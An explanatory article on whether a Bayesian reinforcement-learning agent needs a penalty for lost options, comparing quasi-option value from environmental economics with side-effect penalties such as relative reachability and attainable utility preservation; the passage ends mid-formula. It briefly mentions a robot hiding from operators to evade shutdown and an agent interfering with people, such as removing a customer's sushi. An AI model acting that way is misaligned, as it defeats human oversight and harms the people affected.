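# Whether a fully Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent needs a separate penalty for losing options

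## Quasi-option value, Bayesian agents and option-preservation penalties

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent chooses actions to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. Some actions are irreversible, meaning that the agent cannot afterwards return to certain earlier states or choices without an unacceptable sacrifice. To make agents careful with such actions, researchers have proposed an option-preservation penalty, which they subtract from the reward when an action reduces or changes what the agent could achieve later. Environmental economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when they tried to work out how much extra a wilderness is worth because preserving it today keeps open the choice of developing it later. Their answer bears on whether a well-built agent needs the penalty.

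Suppose a robot is clearing out a workshop and an old cabinet is in its way. It can break up the cabinet today and earn a small extra reward for finishing sooner, or work around it until tomorrow, when the owner comes back and the robot learns whether anyone needs it. If the robot waits, the cabinet is still there if somebody needs it, and if nobody does, the robot can break it up then and has lost only a little time. Should the designers add a penalty for destroying the cabinet, or will a robot that reasons properly about what it will learn tomorrow already wait whenever waiting is worth the delay?

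### The value of waiting in economics

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, studied this choice with natural land instead of the cabinet. Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced the unknown future payoffs with their current expected values and compared the totals. This analysis is naive because it ignores later learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calls the practice seemingly irrational and says he followed it himself. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value, which is the gain, given that one waits, from being able to use later information before making an irreversible choice.

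Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, turns this into a formula. Suppose the robot has left the cabinet alone today. Write $x$ for tomorrow's choice, break or keep, $\theta$ for the facts that nobody knows yet, and $u(x,\theta)$ for tomorrow's payoff. Then

$$\text{QOV} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_x u(x,\theta)\big] - \max_x \mathbb{E}\big[u(x,\theta)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\theta$ at today's probabilities. On the left the choice comes after the facts and can differ from case to case. On the right a single choice has to serve for every case. The difference is never negative, since a decision maker who hears the news can always disregard it.

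Quasi-option value is defined given that one waits, so it compares waiting with new information to waiting without it and leaves out the payoff from acting now. It can therefore be large even if breaking the cabinet today has such a high payoff that no news could justify the delay. For this reason, Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes it from the value of information in the whole decision, which is how much being able to act on information raises the expected payoff. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's option value is a related measure from finance. Fisher took it to be equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger shows that they differ, since only the financial measure must be zero when investing at once is best.

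*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains that waiting has this kind of value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The robot would have no reason to wait if it already knew that nobody wanted the cabinet, if a carpenter could rebuild the cabinet for free, or if the owner were never coming back.

The value of learning can sometimes favour development over leaving things alone. Smith, Desvousges and Freeman (1985), in *Valuing Changes in Hazardous Waste Risks*, point out that this happens when a little development is the only way to get the information that matters. If the robot could find out what the cabinet holds only by prising off its back, the prospect of learning would be a reason to prise it off.

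Quasi-option value is called "quasi" because Burton Weisbrod had already used "option value" in 1964 for the amount that people might pay, beyond their expected benefit, to keep something available that they may or may not want to use, such as a park. Later work tied this amount to risk aversion. Smith and colleagues' volume defines it as the difference between the largest fixed payment a person would commit to today and the average of what access would turn out to be worth to that person. The difference can have either sign. For example, a risk-averse person who would visit the park only in prosperous years dislikes committing to pay in lean years too, and so offers less than the average benefit. Quasi-option value, by contrast, arises even for a risk-neutral decision maker, who cares only about expected payoffs. It is therefore the relevant concept for a reinforcement-learning agent, which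 in the standard setting maximises expected reward.

Economists have also used "quasi-option value" for something that looks much more like a penalty. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, separates the gain defined above from a "shadow tax" on development, which he traces to John Krutilla and Fisher. The tax is the charge that would lead a planner who ignores future learning to develop only as much land as a planner who foresees it. Its size depends on the mistake it corrects. The case for a similar penalty on a robot therefore depends a good deal on whether the robot already takes future learning into account.

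### An agent that plans through its own learning

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. In the version that Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, use, it consists of

- a set of states $s$ and a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$;
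- probabilities for the starting state;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, here between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Discounting makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. The agent's return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy maximises the expected return.

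The robot in the workshop faces a complication, in that it does not know which process it is in. In one, somebody needs the cabinet and breaking it does great harm. In another, nobody does. The prior $p(M)$ is the set of probabilities that the agent gives to the possible environments and goals, each written as a process $M$, before it has any evidence. As it acts it builds up a history $h$, the full record of states, actions and rewards so far. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the revised probabilities

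$$p(M\mid h) \propto p(h\mid M)\,p(M).$$

A process gains weight to the extent that it made the observed history likely.

A Bayes-adaptive decision process folds this learning into the model. Its state is the pair $(s,h)$, the physical state together with the history. Its rewards and transitions are averages over the posterior:

$$\bar R(s,h,a)=\sum_M p(M\mid h)\,R_M(s,a),$$

$$\bar T(s',r\mid s,h,a)=\sum_M p(M\mid h)\,T_M(s'\mid s,a)\,P_M(r\mid s,a,s').$$

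Here $R_M$ and $T_M$ are the rewards and transitions of process $M$, and $P_M$ is the probability in $M$ of receiving reward $r$ on that step. Ignorance about the world has become ordinary chance inside a process whose rules the agent knows, and the standard equation of dynamic programming, the Bellman equation, applies:

$$V^*(s,h)=\max_a\Big[\bar R(s,h,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',r}\bar T(s',r\mid s,h,a)\,V^*(s',h')\Big].$$

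$V^*(s,h)$ is the best expected return from physical state $s$ after history $h$. The maximum is taken over the actions available now. The first term in the brackets is the expected immediate reward. The sum covers every possible next state and reward, weighted by probability and discounted by $\gamma$. The new history $h'$ is $h$ with the latest action, reward and state added.

The $h'$ matters most here, because the value on the right-hand side already contains another maximum, which the agent takes after it receives the new observation. When the robot calculates the value of leaving the cabinet standing, it considers each thing it might learn from the owner and the best action in each case. Lidayan and colleagues write that the optimal policy must "plan through its own learning". A Bayes-adaptive agent is one that follows such a policy, maximising expected reward under its prior while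 planning for what it will learn and how it will then act.

How cautious or curious the agent is depends on its discount factor and its prior. In Lidayan and colleagues' illustration, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that is a reliable source of food, and one time in ten a neighbouring bush is better. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the optimal policy is to spend energy checking the bush, since the caterpillar can return to the weed if the bush is empty. With a low discount factor, it stays and eats. Similarly, a Bayes-adaptive robot may break the cabinet today if its prior makes it very unlikely that anyone needs it.

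Resource economists had independently arrived at much the same equation. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, writes it for a planner who manages a forest or a fishery, where the state consists of the remaining stock and the planner's current beliefs. The main difference is that this planner receives the same information whatever he does, whereas a Bayes-adaptive agent's actions partly determine what it observes.

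### Two penalties for lost options

Designers can compute an option-preservation penalty without writing down any prior over what people want. In the general form of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task. The designers have three things to choose. The baseline is the course of events against which they measure lost options, and it supplies the comparison state $s'$. The deviation measure $d$ is a number for how far the actual state falls short of, or differs from, that comparison state. The strength $\lambda$ sets how much the difference costs in units of task reward.

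The choice of baseline can give the agent a bad incentive. An obvious candidate is the agent's starting state, but the world changes even when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the starting state once the sushi is eaten, so an agent with this baseline can lower its penalty by taking the sushi away before the customer eats it.

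Suppose the baseline is inaction instead: the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer may now eat in peace, but a different oddity appears. Let a robot earn a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it drops from the end and breaks. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so a whole vase now counts as a deviation, and the robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the comparison is with a world in which the agent left out only its latest action. Each action then incurs its charge once, and undoing a rescue brings no saving. (Some harm comes late, as when a robot sets a vase on the belt and it breaks several steps afterwards. To catch this, the designers run both worlds forward with the agent idle and compare them along the way.)

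Relative reachability is a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. It starts from a measure of how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$\text{Reach}(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the journey takes under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. The result is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation measure is the average loss over all states. With $c$ for the current state, $b$ for the comparison state that the baseline supplies and $n$ for the number of states, it is

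$$d(c;b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\big[\text{Reach}(b;y)-\text{Reach}(c;y)\big]_{+},$$

where the subscript $+$ turns negative differences into zero, so that states which have become easier to reach do not offset the losses.

A robot is crossing a living room with a vase on the shortest path. If it knocks the vase over, the reachability of every future state with the vase intact falls to zero, and each of those states adds to the penalty. Walking around the vase takes slightly longer but cuts off no states. Breaking a hundred vases would cut off far more states than breaking one, so the penalty grows with the damage. However, the average gives every state equal weight, even those nobody would ever want.

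Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, due to Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, puts goals where relative reachability has states. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals $R_1,\dots,R_n$, reward functions other than the assigned one that serve only to measure which options remain. For each of them, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on pursues goal $i$ as well as it can. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

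$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The baseline is again stepwise inaction. The denominator must be positive, and dividing by it keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that might spill paint. A spill interferes with the many goals that involve a clean floor, so it makes many of the differences in the sum large at once. The designers may have failed to write down the goal they had in mind, but the same spills would probably interfere with that goal too, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often protect its ability to pursue the intended one. Turner and colleagues tested this idea in small grid worlds.

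AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. AUP includes gains to discourage the robot from evading shutdown. Hiding from operators who are about to switch it off would improve the robot's prospects on almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

Turner and colleagues suggest reading $\lambda$, loosely, as the designers' belief about how far the assigned reward might be wrong. A Bayes-adaptive agent can represent such a belief in its prior, so people disagree about whether it needs a penalty as well. Some argue that it does not, because a correct expected-value calculation already includes the value of waiting, and adding a penalty counts the same lost options twice. Others see the penalty as a simple approximation to the Bayesian solution, which is what an agent would do if it were properly unsure of its goals.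 The penalty may instead be useful because it compensates for a misspecified prior or model, one that gives the truth no weight or far too little, or that is wrong about how observations bear on it. Still others would leave the reward alone and put the caution into the decision rule, so that the agent no longer simply maximises expected reward under a single prior.

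## The view that a correct analysis already counts the value of waiting

The main argument against a separate penalty comes from economists trying to define quasi-option value. In *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) hold that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit of preservation if the analyst "takes proper account of the implications of prospects for gaining information". Only an analyst who has left out those prospects needs the extra term. A Bayes-adaptive agent always includes them, so on this view a penalty for lost options counts the same loss twice. The workshop cabinet example is simple enough to calculate the effect of this double counting.

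### The cabinet in numbers

If the robot breaks up the cabinet today, it earns a reward $B$ for finishing early. Tomorrow it also receives +10 for the cleared space if nobody needs the cabinet, or −12 if somebody does. The robot gives these two cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it waits, it gives up $B$, but the owner comes back and tells it whether anybody needs the cabinet. It can then break up the cabinet for the same +10 or −12, or leave it standing for 0. A day is too short for discounting to matter.

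Breaking the cabinet today is worth

$$B + 0.6\times 10 + 0.4\times(-12) = B + 1.2.$$

If the owner will have no news tomorrow, the robot will face the same gamble then. It would break the cabinet, since 1.2 is better than 0, so waiting is worth 1.2. If the owner will have news, the robot will break the cabinet only in the good case, so waiting is worth $0.6\times 10 + 0.4\times 0 = 6$. The quasi-option value is the difference, 4.8.

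That figure is also the expected loss the robot avoids by waiting for the news, 0.4 times 12. When acting looks good on average, as it does here, an agent without the news would act, so learning the news first lets it avoid the loss in the bad case. When acting looks bad on average, an agent without the news would hold back, so learning the news first lets it collect a gain it would have missed. Fisher and Hanemann's model implies that quasi-option value is always the smaller of the expected loss avoided and the expected gain collected. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reaches the same result by treating the project as a financial asset, and finds that the value is tent-shaped, low when the project is plainly bad or plainly good and highest in between. If the robot were 90 per cent sure that nobody needed the cabinet, the quasi-option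 value would be only 1.2.

A naive agent ignores the news, so it compares $B+1.2$ with 1.2 and breaks the cabinet today whenever $B$ is above 0. A correct agent compares $B+1.2$ with 6 and breaks it today only when $B$ is above 4.8. If the designers subtract 4.8 from the reward for breaking the cabinet today, the naive agent compares $B+1.2-4.8$ with 1.2 and breaks it when $B$ is above 4.8, which is the correct threshold. The correct agent compares $B+1.2-4.8$ with 6 and now breaks it only when $B$ is above 9.6.

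| Reward for acting today, $B$ | Worth of acting today | Naive agent | Correct agent | Correct agent with a charge of 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | waits | waits | waits |
| 2 | 3.2 | acts | waits | waits |
| 6 | 7.2 | acts | acts | waits |
| 10 | 11.2 | acts | acts | acts |

The needless penalty makes a correct agent count the value of waiting twice, so it waits when it should act if $B$ is between 4.8 and 9.6. Each such mistake loses it $B-4.8$, which is 1.2 when $B$ is 6 and approaches 4.8 as $B$ nears 9.6. If $B$ is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 9.6, this agent loses 1.2 on average. The naive agent without a penalty, which doesn't count the value of waiting at all, loses the same average amount by acting too soon when $B$ is below 4.8.

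Most owners would much rather the agent leave an unwanted cabinet standing for another day than break a needed one. That preference is a reason to think that −12 is too mild a figure for breaking a needed cabinet. If the true figure is −30, a correct agent that knows it will be more careful without a separate penalty.

### A product of the analysis

Fisher and Hanemann were replying to A. M. Freeman's 1984 argument that quasi-option value can be negative even when the information arrives by itself. They say this confuses quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which is the value of waiting minus the value of acting now. For the cabinet, the net benefit is $6-(B+1.2)$, or $4.8-B$. When $B$ is 6, the net benefit is −1.2 and the robot should act now, but the quasi-option value is still 4.8. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which one then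 weighs against its costs as usual, and not that an irreversible action must be a mistake.

Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is, in his words, "a product of an appropriately structured decision analysis" and not an input to one. For the cabinet, an analyst finds the 4.8 by calculating what waiting is worth with the news, then without it, and subtracting. After the first calculation, the analyst already knows whether to wait. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* quotes a later textbook by Freeman and others, which says that someone who can find the best sequence of decisions "has no reason to calculate quasi-option value". The handbook adds that the literature still often lists quasi-option value among the components of an environment's total value.

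Some of the economists' own wording encourages this. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, describe "a kind of extra benefit" that attaches to the reversible choice, and they add it to the benefits of preservation in their decision rule. Their example is a tract of Mexican mountain land where a wild perennial relative of corn grows. If the tract survives, breeders might use the plant to develop a cheaper crop, though Fisher and Hanemann put the chance of any gain at one in four. They estimate the expected future benefits at $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it, and the option value at $0.328 billion. A planner who ignores learning would develop the land if development had any advantage in current benefits, while one who foresees learning would require that advantage to exceed the option value.

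Adding the option value is legitimate here because the rest of the comparison is naive. The same is true of the cabinet example if we set out the sum their way. The blind value of the future is 1.2 whether the robot acts or waits, so it cancels, leaving $B$ for acting and 0 for waiting. We must then add 4.8 to the value of waiting to get the right answer. If we had started with 6 as the value of waiting, adding 4.8 would count the option value twice.

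The size of the penalty needed also depends on how naive the agent is. The naive agent considered so far knows that it could break the cabinet tomorrow. A cruder agent thinks it must break the cabinet now or never, so it compares $B+1.2$ with 0 and acts whenever $B$ is above −1.2. A penalty of 4.8 raises this threshold only to 3.6, which is still below the correct threshold of 4.8. The missing 1.2 is what Traeger calls the simple option value, the value of being able to carry out the project later even if no news arrives. His rule is to go ahead today only if the now-or-never net value is greater than the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. For the cabinet this means $B+1.2 > 4.8+1.2$, which gives the correct threshold of 4.8. The cruder agent therefore needs a penalty of 6, the less crude one needs 4.8, and the correct agent needs none.

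### Conrad, Hanemann and the value of information

If quasi-option value comes from being able to use information, it may simply be the value of information. Jon Conrad's *Information, Option, and Existence Value* (1979) related the value of keeping a resource available, and of knowing that it exists, to the expected value of perfect information. His *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information* (1980) then treated quasi-option value and the expected value of information as equivalent. Hanemann objected that the two are equal only in some cases, because quasi-option value is conditional on the agent waiting.

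Suppose $B$ is 2. If the robot expects no news, its best plan is to break the cabinet today, which is worth 3.2. If it expects news, its best plan is to wait, which is worth 6. The value of information in the whole problem is the difference, 2.8. The quasi-option value is still 4.8, because it is measured against waiting without news, which is worth only 1.2 and which the robot would not choose.

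The difference matters if the robot has to pay for the news. Suppose the owner will come only if the robot pays a taxi fare of 3. If it pays and waits, it ends up with 3, which is less than the 3.2 it could get by acting today, so it should not pay. A robot that valued the news at 4.8 would pay the fare. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper states the rule that information is not worth buying if it costs more than the difference in value between the best plan with it and the best plan without it.

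It matters just as much to anyone setting a penalty. For $B$ between 0 and 4.8, the value of information is $4.8-B$. If the designers penalized a naive agent by this amount for breaking the cabinet today, it would act whenever $B$ exceeded $4.8-B$, which is whenever $B$ exceeded 2.4. It would therefore still act too soon when $B$ was between 2.4 and 4.8. A penalty equal to the full conditional value, 4.8, corrects this.

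Hanemann's abstract describes option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information, which leaves the direction of the bound unclear. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper spells it out: option value is at least as large as the value of information. They go through three cases, which the cabinet reproduces:

- If $B$ is 0 or less, the robot waits whether or not it expects news, and the two values are both 4.8.
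- If $B$ is between 0 and 4.8, it waits only because it expects news. The value of information is $4.8-B$, which is smaller than 4.8.
- If $B$ is 4.8 or more, acting today is at least as good as waiting for the news, so the information is worth nothing. The quasi-option value remains 4.8.

Conrad's equivalence holds when the agent waits either way. According to Graham-Tomasi, Conrad implicitly assumed this, which is why the two quantities are equal in his numerical example.

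The 2015 finance paper uses a factory example from Dixit and Pindyck. The factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now and, from next year, will sell permanently for either 300 or 100, with equal probability. At a 10 per cent interest rate, building now is worth 600, committing today to build next year is worth 545, and waiting to see the price before deciding is worth 773. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting and committing to build next year, about 227, but learning the price before deciding raises the value of the best plan by only 173, from 600 to 773.

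The same paper disputes Hanemann's bound, arguing that the value of information can sometimes exceed the quasi-option value. But it measures the value of information against an agent that must act now or never. Suppose $B$ is −1, so that hurrying does slight harm. An agent that must act now or never can get 0.2, while one that can wait for the news gets 6. The difference of 5.8 exceeds the quasi-option value, but 1 of it comes from being able to wait, since an agent that could wait but would learn nothing gets 1.2. The information adds only the other 4.8, so Hanemann's bound holds.

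These figures all depend on the choice being all or nothing. When a planner can develop any fraction of the land and each further hectare brings a smaller benefit, the shadow tax is a charge per hectare, while the value of information is a difference between two totals, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to match. Graham-Tomasi shows that the right tax is the expected later loss from developing one more hectare today, counting only the outcomes in which the planner would want that hectare back.

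### The same sum in the agent's own equation

The Bayes-adaptive agent makes this calculation whenever it applies its Bellman equation. At the start its history contains nothing about the cabinet's usefulness. If it breaks the cabinet, the equation gives $B$ plus the average of what follows, $B+1.2$ as before. If it waits, the immediate reward is 0, and the equation gives the average over the owner's two possible answers, with the best action after each:

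$$0.6\,\max(10,0)+0.4\,\max(-12,0)=6.$$

A naive planner averages first and chooses afterwards:

$$\max(0.6\times 10-0.4\times 12,\;0)=1.2.$$

Both planners use the same payoffs and probabilities, so the whole 4.8 comes from the order of the two operations. The agent counts option value as part of the value of waiting, although no term in the Bellman equation is labelled "option value". Someone who looked only at the reward function might therefore conclude that the agent had overlooked it.

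Lidayan and colleagues prove that some kinds of added reward leave a Bayesian agent's best behaviour unchanged. But a fixed penalty for breaking the cabinet today can change that behaviour, because it moves the threshold for breaking the cabinet.

The penalties that designers actually use would also work a little differently from the charge in the table. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation apply on every day, so the robot would have to pay for breaking the cabinet tomorrow as well. Let the charge be $k$ on either day, with $k$ below 10. Acting today is then worth $B+1.2-k$, and waiting is worth $0.6\,(10-k)$. The robot acts today if

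$$B > 4.8+0.4\,k.$$

With a charge of 4.8, the threshold is 6.72. This is still too high, but by less than before, because a robot that waits will probably incur the charge anyway. A charge above 10 is worse, because the robot then leaves the cabinet standing tomorrow even after the owner has told it that nobody wants it, so the news has no value to the robot.

Neither penalty measures quasi-option value. If the robot already knew that nobody needed the cabinet, the quasi-option value would be zero, but relative reachability would still penalize the robot for breaking it. Someone who holds that a correct agent needs no penalty can therefore object that the agent has already allowed for anything it might learn, and that when there is nothing to learn, the penalty protects options the agent has correctly judged to be worthless.

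This argument assumes that the prior is right, that the agent solves its equation exactly, and that the reward includes everything that matters. If one of these assumptions fails, a penalty that compensates for the failure does not count anything twice.

### Why free information never hurts

That quasi-option value is never negative is a case of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967: an agent that maximises expected utility never lowers it, by its own reckoning, by looking at free information before it chooses. Write $y$ for what the agent may observe, $a$ for an action and $\theta$ for the unknown facts. Then

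$$\sum_y p(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid y]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)].$$

The proof starts with an agent that ignores the observation and takes the action that looked best beforehand. On average, this agent gets exactly what it expected at the start. Choosing again after each observation is at least as good, and it is better if some observation the agent thinks possible would make another action strictly better.

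The theorem needs several assumptions. The information must be free, so a lost $B$ or a taxi fare must be subtracted separately. The agent must revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, then maximise expected utility, and it must foresee that it will do both. The same actions must still be available once it has the information, with the same payoffs. If the owner would lock the workshop on arrival, the robot could not break the cabinet tomorrow, and waiting for the news might leave it worse off. Finding out must also not change the facts, as it might if asking about the cabinet made somebody decide to want it.

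Good's result holds on average, by the agent's own probabilities, so a particular piece of news can still mislead the agent. Suppose the owner is away and a neighbour reports instead, and the neighbour is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the cabinet is wanted. The robot breaks the cabinet if the neighbour calls it unwanted. Overall, it has an 8 per cent chance of destroying a cabinet somebody needs and a 12 per cent chance of keeping one nobody wants. Waiting and getting the report is still better than waiting and getting no report.

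| How often the report is right | Worth of waiting for it | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.00 | 4.80 |
| 80% | 3.84 | 2.64 |
| 60% | 1.68 | 0.48 |
| 55% | 1.20 | 0 |

At 55 per cent, the neighbour is so unreliable that the robot would break the cabinet whatever the report. Because the report cannot change the decision, it is worth nothing, and the robot has no reason to wait for it. The last column also gives the value of $B$ above which a correct agent acts today, so a less reliable report lowers the $B$ needed for the agent to act without waiting. A fixed charge of 4.8 would be the right correction for a naive agent only if the report were perfect.

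Graham-Tomasi proves a general result of this kind for a planner who chooses how much land to develop. In his two-period model, replacing a study with a more informative one either raises the shadow tax or leaves it unchanged. The tax is unchanged if every possible finding of either study would lead the planner to develop more land later, or if every one would make the planner stop.

Good's theorem concerns how much an agent can expect to gain from information, not whether the prospect of information makes it more cautious. Graham-Tomasi's 1993 paper distinguishes this gain from what he calls the irreversibility effect, in which the prospect of better information leads to more flexible choices now. In a general model, the effect can fail and the corrective tax can be negative. He finds this surprising, with reason, because an agent needs flexibility to use information. But keeping options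 open also means giving something up, and in some problems that loss grows faster than the value of the information. He recovers the usual result for exhaustible and renewable resources by assuming, among other things, that each further unit of the resource is worth less than the one before. A designer who adds a penalty because learning favours caution is relying on conditions of this sort, while the Bayes-adaptive agent works out whether they hold in each problem.

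### When only acting reveals the facts

So far, the robot has received the news whether or not it touched the cabinet, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. Freeman also considered dependent learning, in which the agent finds out only by acting, and J. R. Miller and F. Lad separately made the same point in 1984. Fisher and Hanemann accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, and remark that this "surely requires no algebra".

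The numbers are still useful. Suppose that the owner is never coming back, so that the robot has to prise off the back of the cabinet to learn anything, and that this does permanent damage, which costs 1 whether or not anybody needs the cabinet. The robot can then decide tomorrow, with full knowledge, whether to break up the rest. Let $B$ be 2. The three plans are worth:

- 1.2 for waiting, since the robot will know no more tomorrow than it does today;
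- 3.2 for breaking up the whole cabinet today;
- $6-1=5$ for prising off the back and then deciding.

A correct agent prises off the back. A naive agent ignores what it would learn and values the same act at $1.2-1=0.2$, so it never seriously considers doing it. To correct the naive agent, the designers would have to give it a bonus of 4.8 for this particular irreversible damage, which is the same size as the previous correction but has the opposite sign.

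Now suppose that the designers instead penalize the correct agent 4.8 for anything irreversible it does today. The value of prising off the back falls to 0.2 and that of breaking up the cabinet to −1.6, so the robot waits. It learns nothing by waiting, and tomorrow it breaks up the cabinet without knowing whether anybody needs it. It gets 1.2 instead of 5. The penalty has made it more reckless with the cabinet, because the only careful way to proceed began with a little damage. A penalty that grows with the number of lost options would be smaller for the back panel than for the whole cabinet. In this example, any penalty below 3.8 on the panel would be harmless, provided the penalty for breaking up the cabinet stayed at 4.8. But the correct agent needs no adjustment for removing the panel, and the naive agent needs a bonus.

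Fisher and Hanemann reply that this situation is less common than the other. They ask whether development is the only source of the information, and if so, how much development is necessary. It is the only source for oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But the uncertainty there is about the benefits of development, whereas in most decisions to which economists have applied quasi-option value, it is about what development would destroy. Research can usually settle that. For example, biologists can test a plant for medicinal properties without clearing the forest it grows in. A proposal to develop the land may prompt the research, but the information still comes from the research.

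On the second question, Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. If so, the argument supports only a token amount of development. After the first trial plot, developing more land teaches nothing, so the remaining land is in the same position as the cabinet whose owner is due tomorrow, and a naive planner needs a tax. If the information comes in more gradually, a larger first step may be best. In the abstract of the version they published in 1987, Fisher and Hanemann call the positive sign of quasi-option value "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

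Their reply is a judgement about land use, supported by examples rather than a count of cases. It applies well to a robot that is unsure whether anybody needs a cabinet, because the robot can ask. It applies less well to an agent learning how an unfamiliar machine behaves with nobody to ask, which, like the oil company, has to learn mostly by trying things. Graham-Tomasi observes that learning will often increase with conservation, as when only a standing forest can be studied, and the reason for waiting is then stronger than when learning is independent of the action. In the Bellman equation the probabilities of the next observation depend on the action, so the agent can account for all these cases without being told which one it faces, whereas a designer who fixes a penalty in advance has to guess which one applies.

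## The view that the penalty is the Bayesian solution in a simpler form

A Bayes-adaptive agent has a reason to wait for news about what people want only if its prior allows for more than one thing they might want. Designers usually give a reinforcement-learning agent a single reward function, which the agent treats as complete and correct. Suppose the robot's reward covers clearing the workshop but leaves out the needs of anyone who might use the cabinet. The robot then expects 10 from breaking the cabinet tomorrow, whatever the owner says. It compares $B+10$ for acting today with 10 for waiting, so it breaks the cabinet today whenever $B$ is above 0. The naive agent had the same threshold because it ignored the news. This robot may plan perfectly, but it still gains nothing by waiting because no news could change its goal.

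One defence of option-preservation penalties is that they supply the missing beliefs.

### Tasks that may come later

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent carrying a box across a room loses nothing by breaking a vase on the way, but it cannot then put flowers in the vase. They therefore treat the current task as the first of two. In the second task, which is still unknown, the agent will have to reach some goal state for a reward of 1. During the first task the agent receives an extra reward for how well it could do on the second:

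$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s),\qquad V_i^*(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

$V_i^*(s)$ is the reachability of goal state $i$ from $s$, as in relative reachability, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best route from $s$ to $i$ takes. $F(i)$ is the probability that state $i$ will be the goal, and Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as equally likely. $D(s)$ is the probability that the second task starts now. It is 1 once the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that, because they interpret the discount factor as the probability that the current task continues for another step. The weight $\beta$ is the importance of the second task relative to the first.

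Each $V_i^*$ assumes that the agent will know its goal when the second task begins and pursue it optimally. So the formula takes the best result for each goal and then averages them, which is how the correct agent got 6 for waiting. This amounts to a Bayesian forecast of the second task under a uniform prior over all states. *Be Considerate* (2021) gives a more general formula that averages over any chosen distribution of value functions and includes this one as a special case when there is no discounting.

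An older method rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state, which is the same as having a single future task with that state as its goal. This stops working when the current task requires something irreversible. A robot making an omelette loses all of this reward when it breaks the first egg, so setting the kitchen on fire would not reduce its reward any further. With many possible future tasks, the fire would still reduce its reward a great deal.

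The extra reward has a drawback of its own, which is that it gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues define this interference incentive by taking away the reward for the current task. If the agent could then earn more than it would by following a default policy, such as doing nothing, it has a reason to interfere. Their smallest example has two states. The default action moves the agent from $x_0$ to $x_1$ with no way back, and another action keeps it in $x_0$, from which it can reach either state. Staying is better whenever

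$$F(0)>(1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent interferes unless people are at least a hundred times as likely to want $x_1$ as $x_0$. For a similar reason, the agent in the sushi restaurant takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has followed the default policy from the beginning. Both agents then set out for the same goal, and the real one earns its reward only when both have arrived. In a deterministic world, this replaces $V_i^*(s)$ with

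$$\min\big(V_i^*(s),\,V_i^*(s')\big),$$

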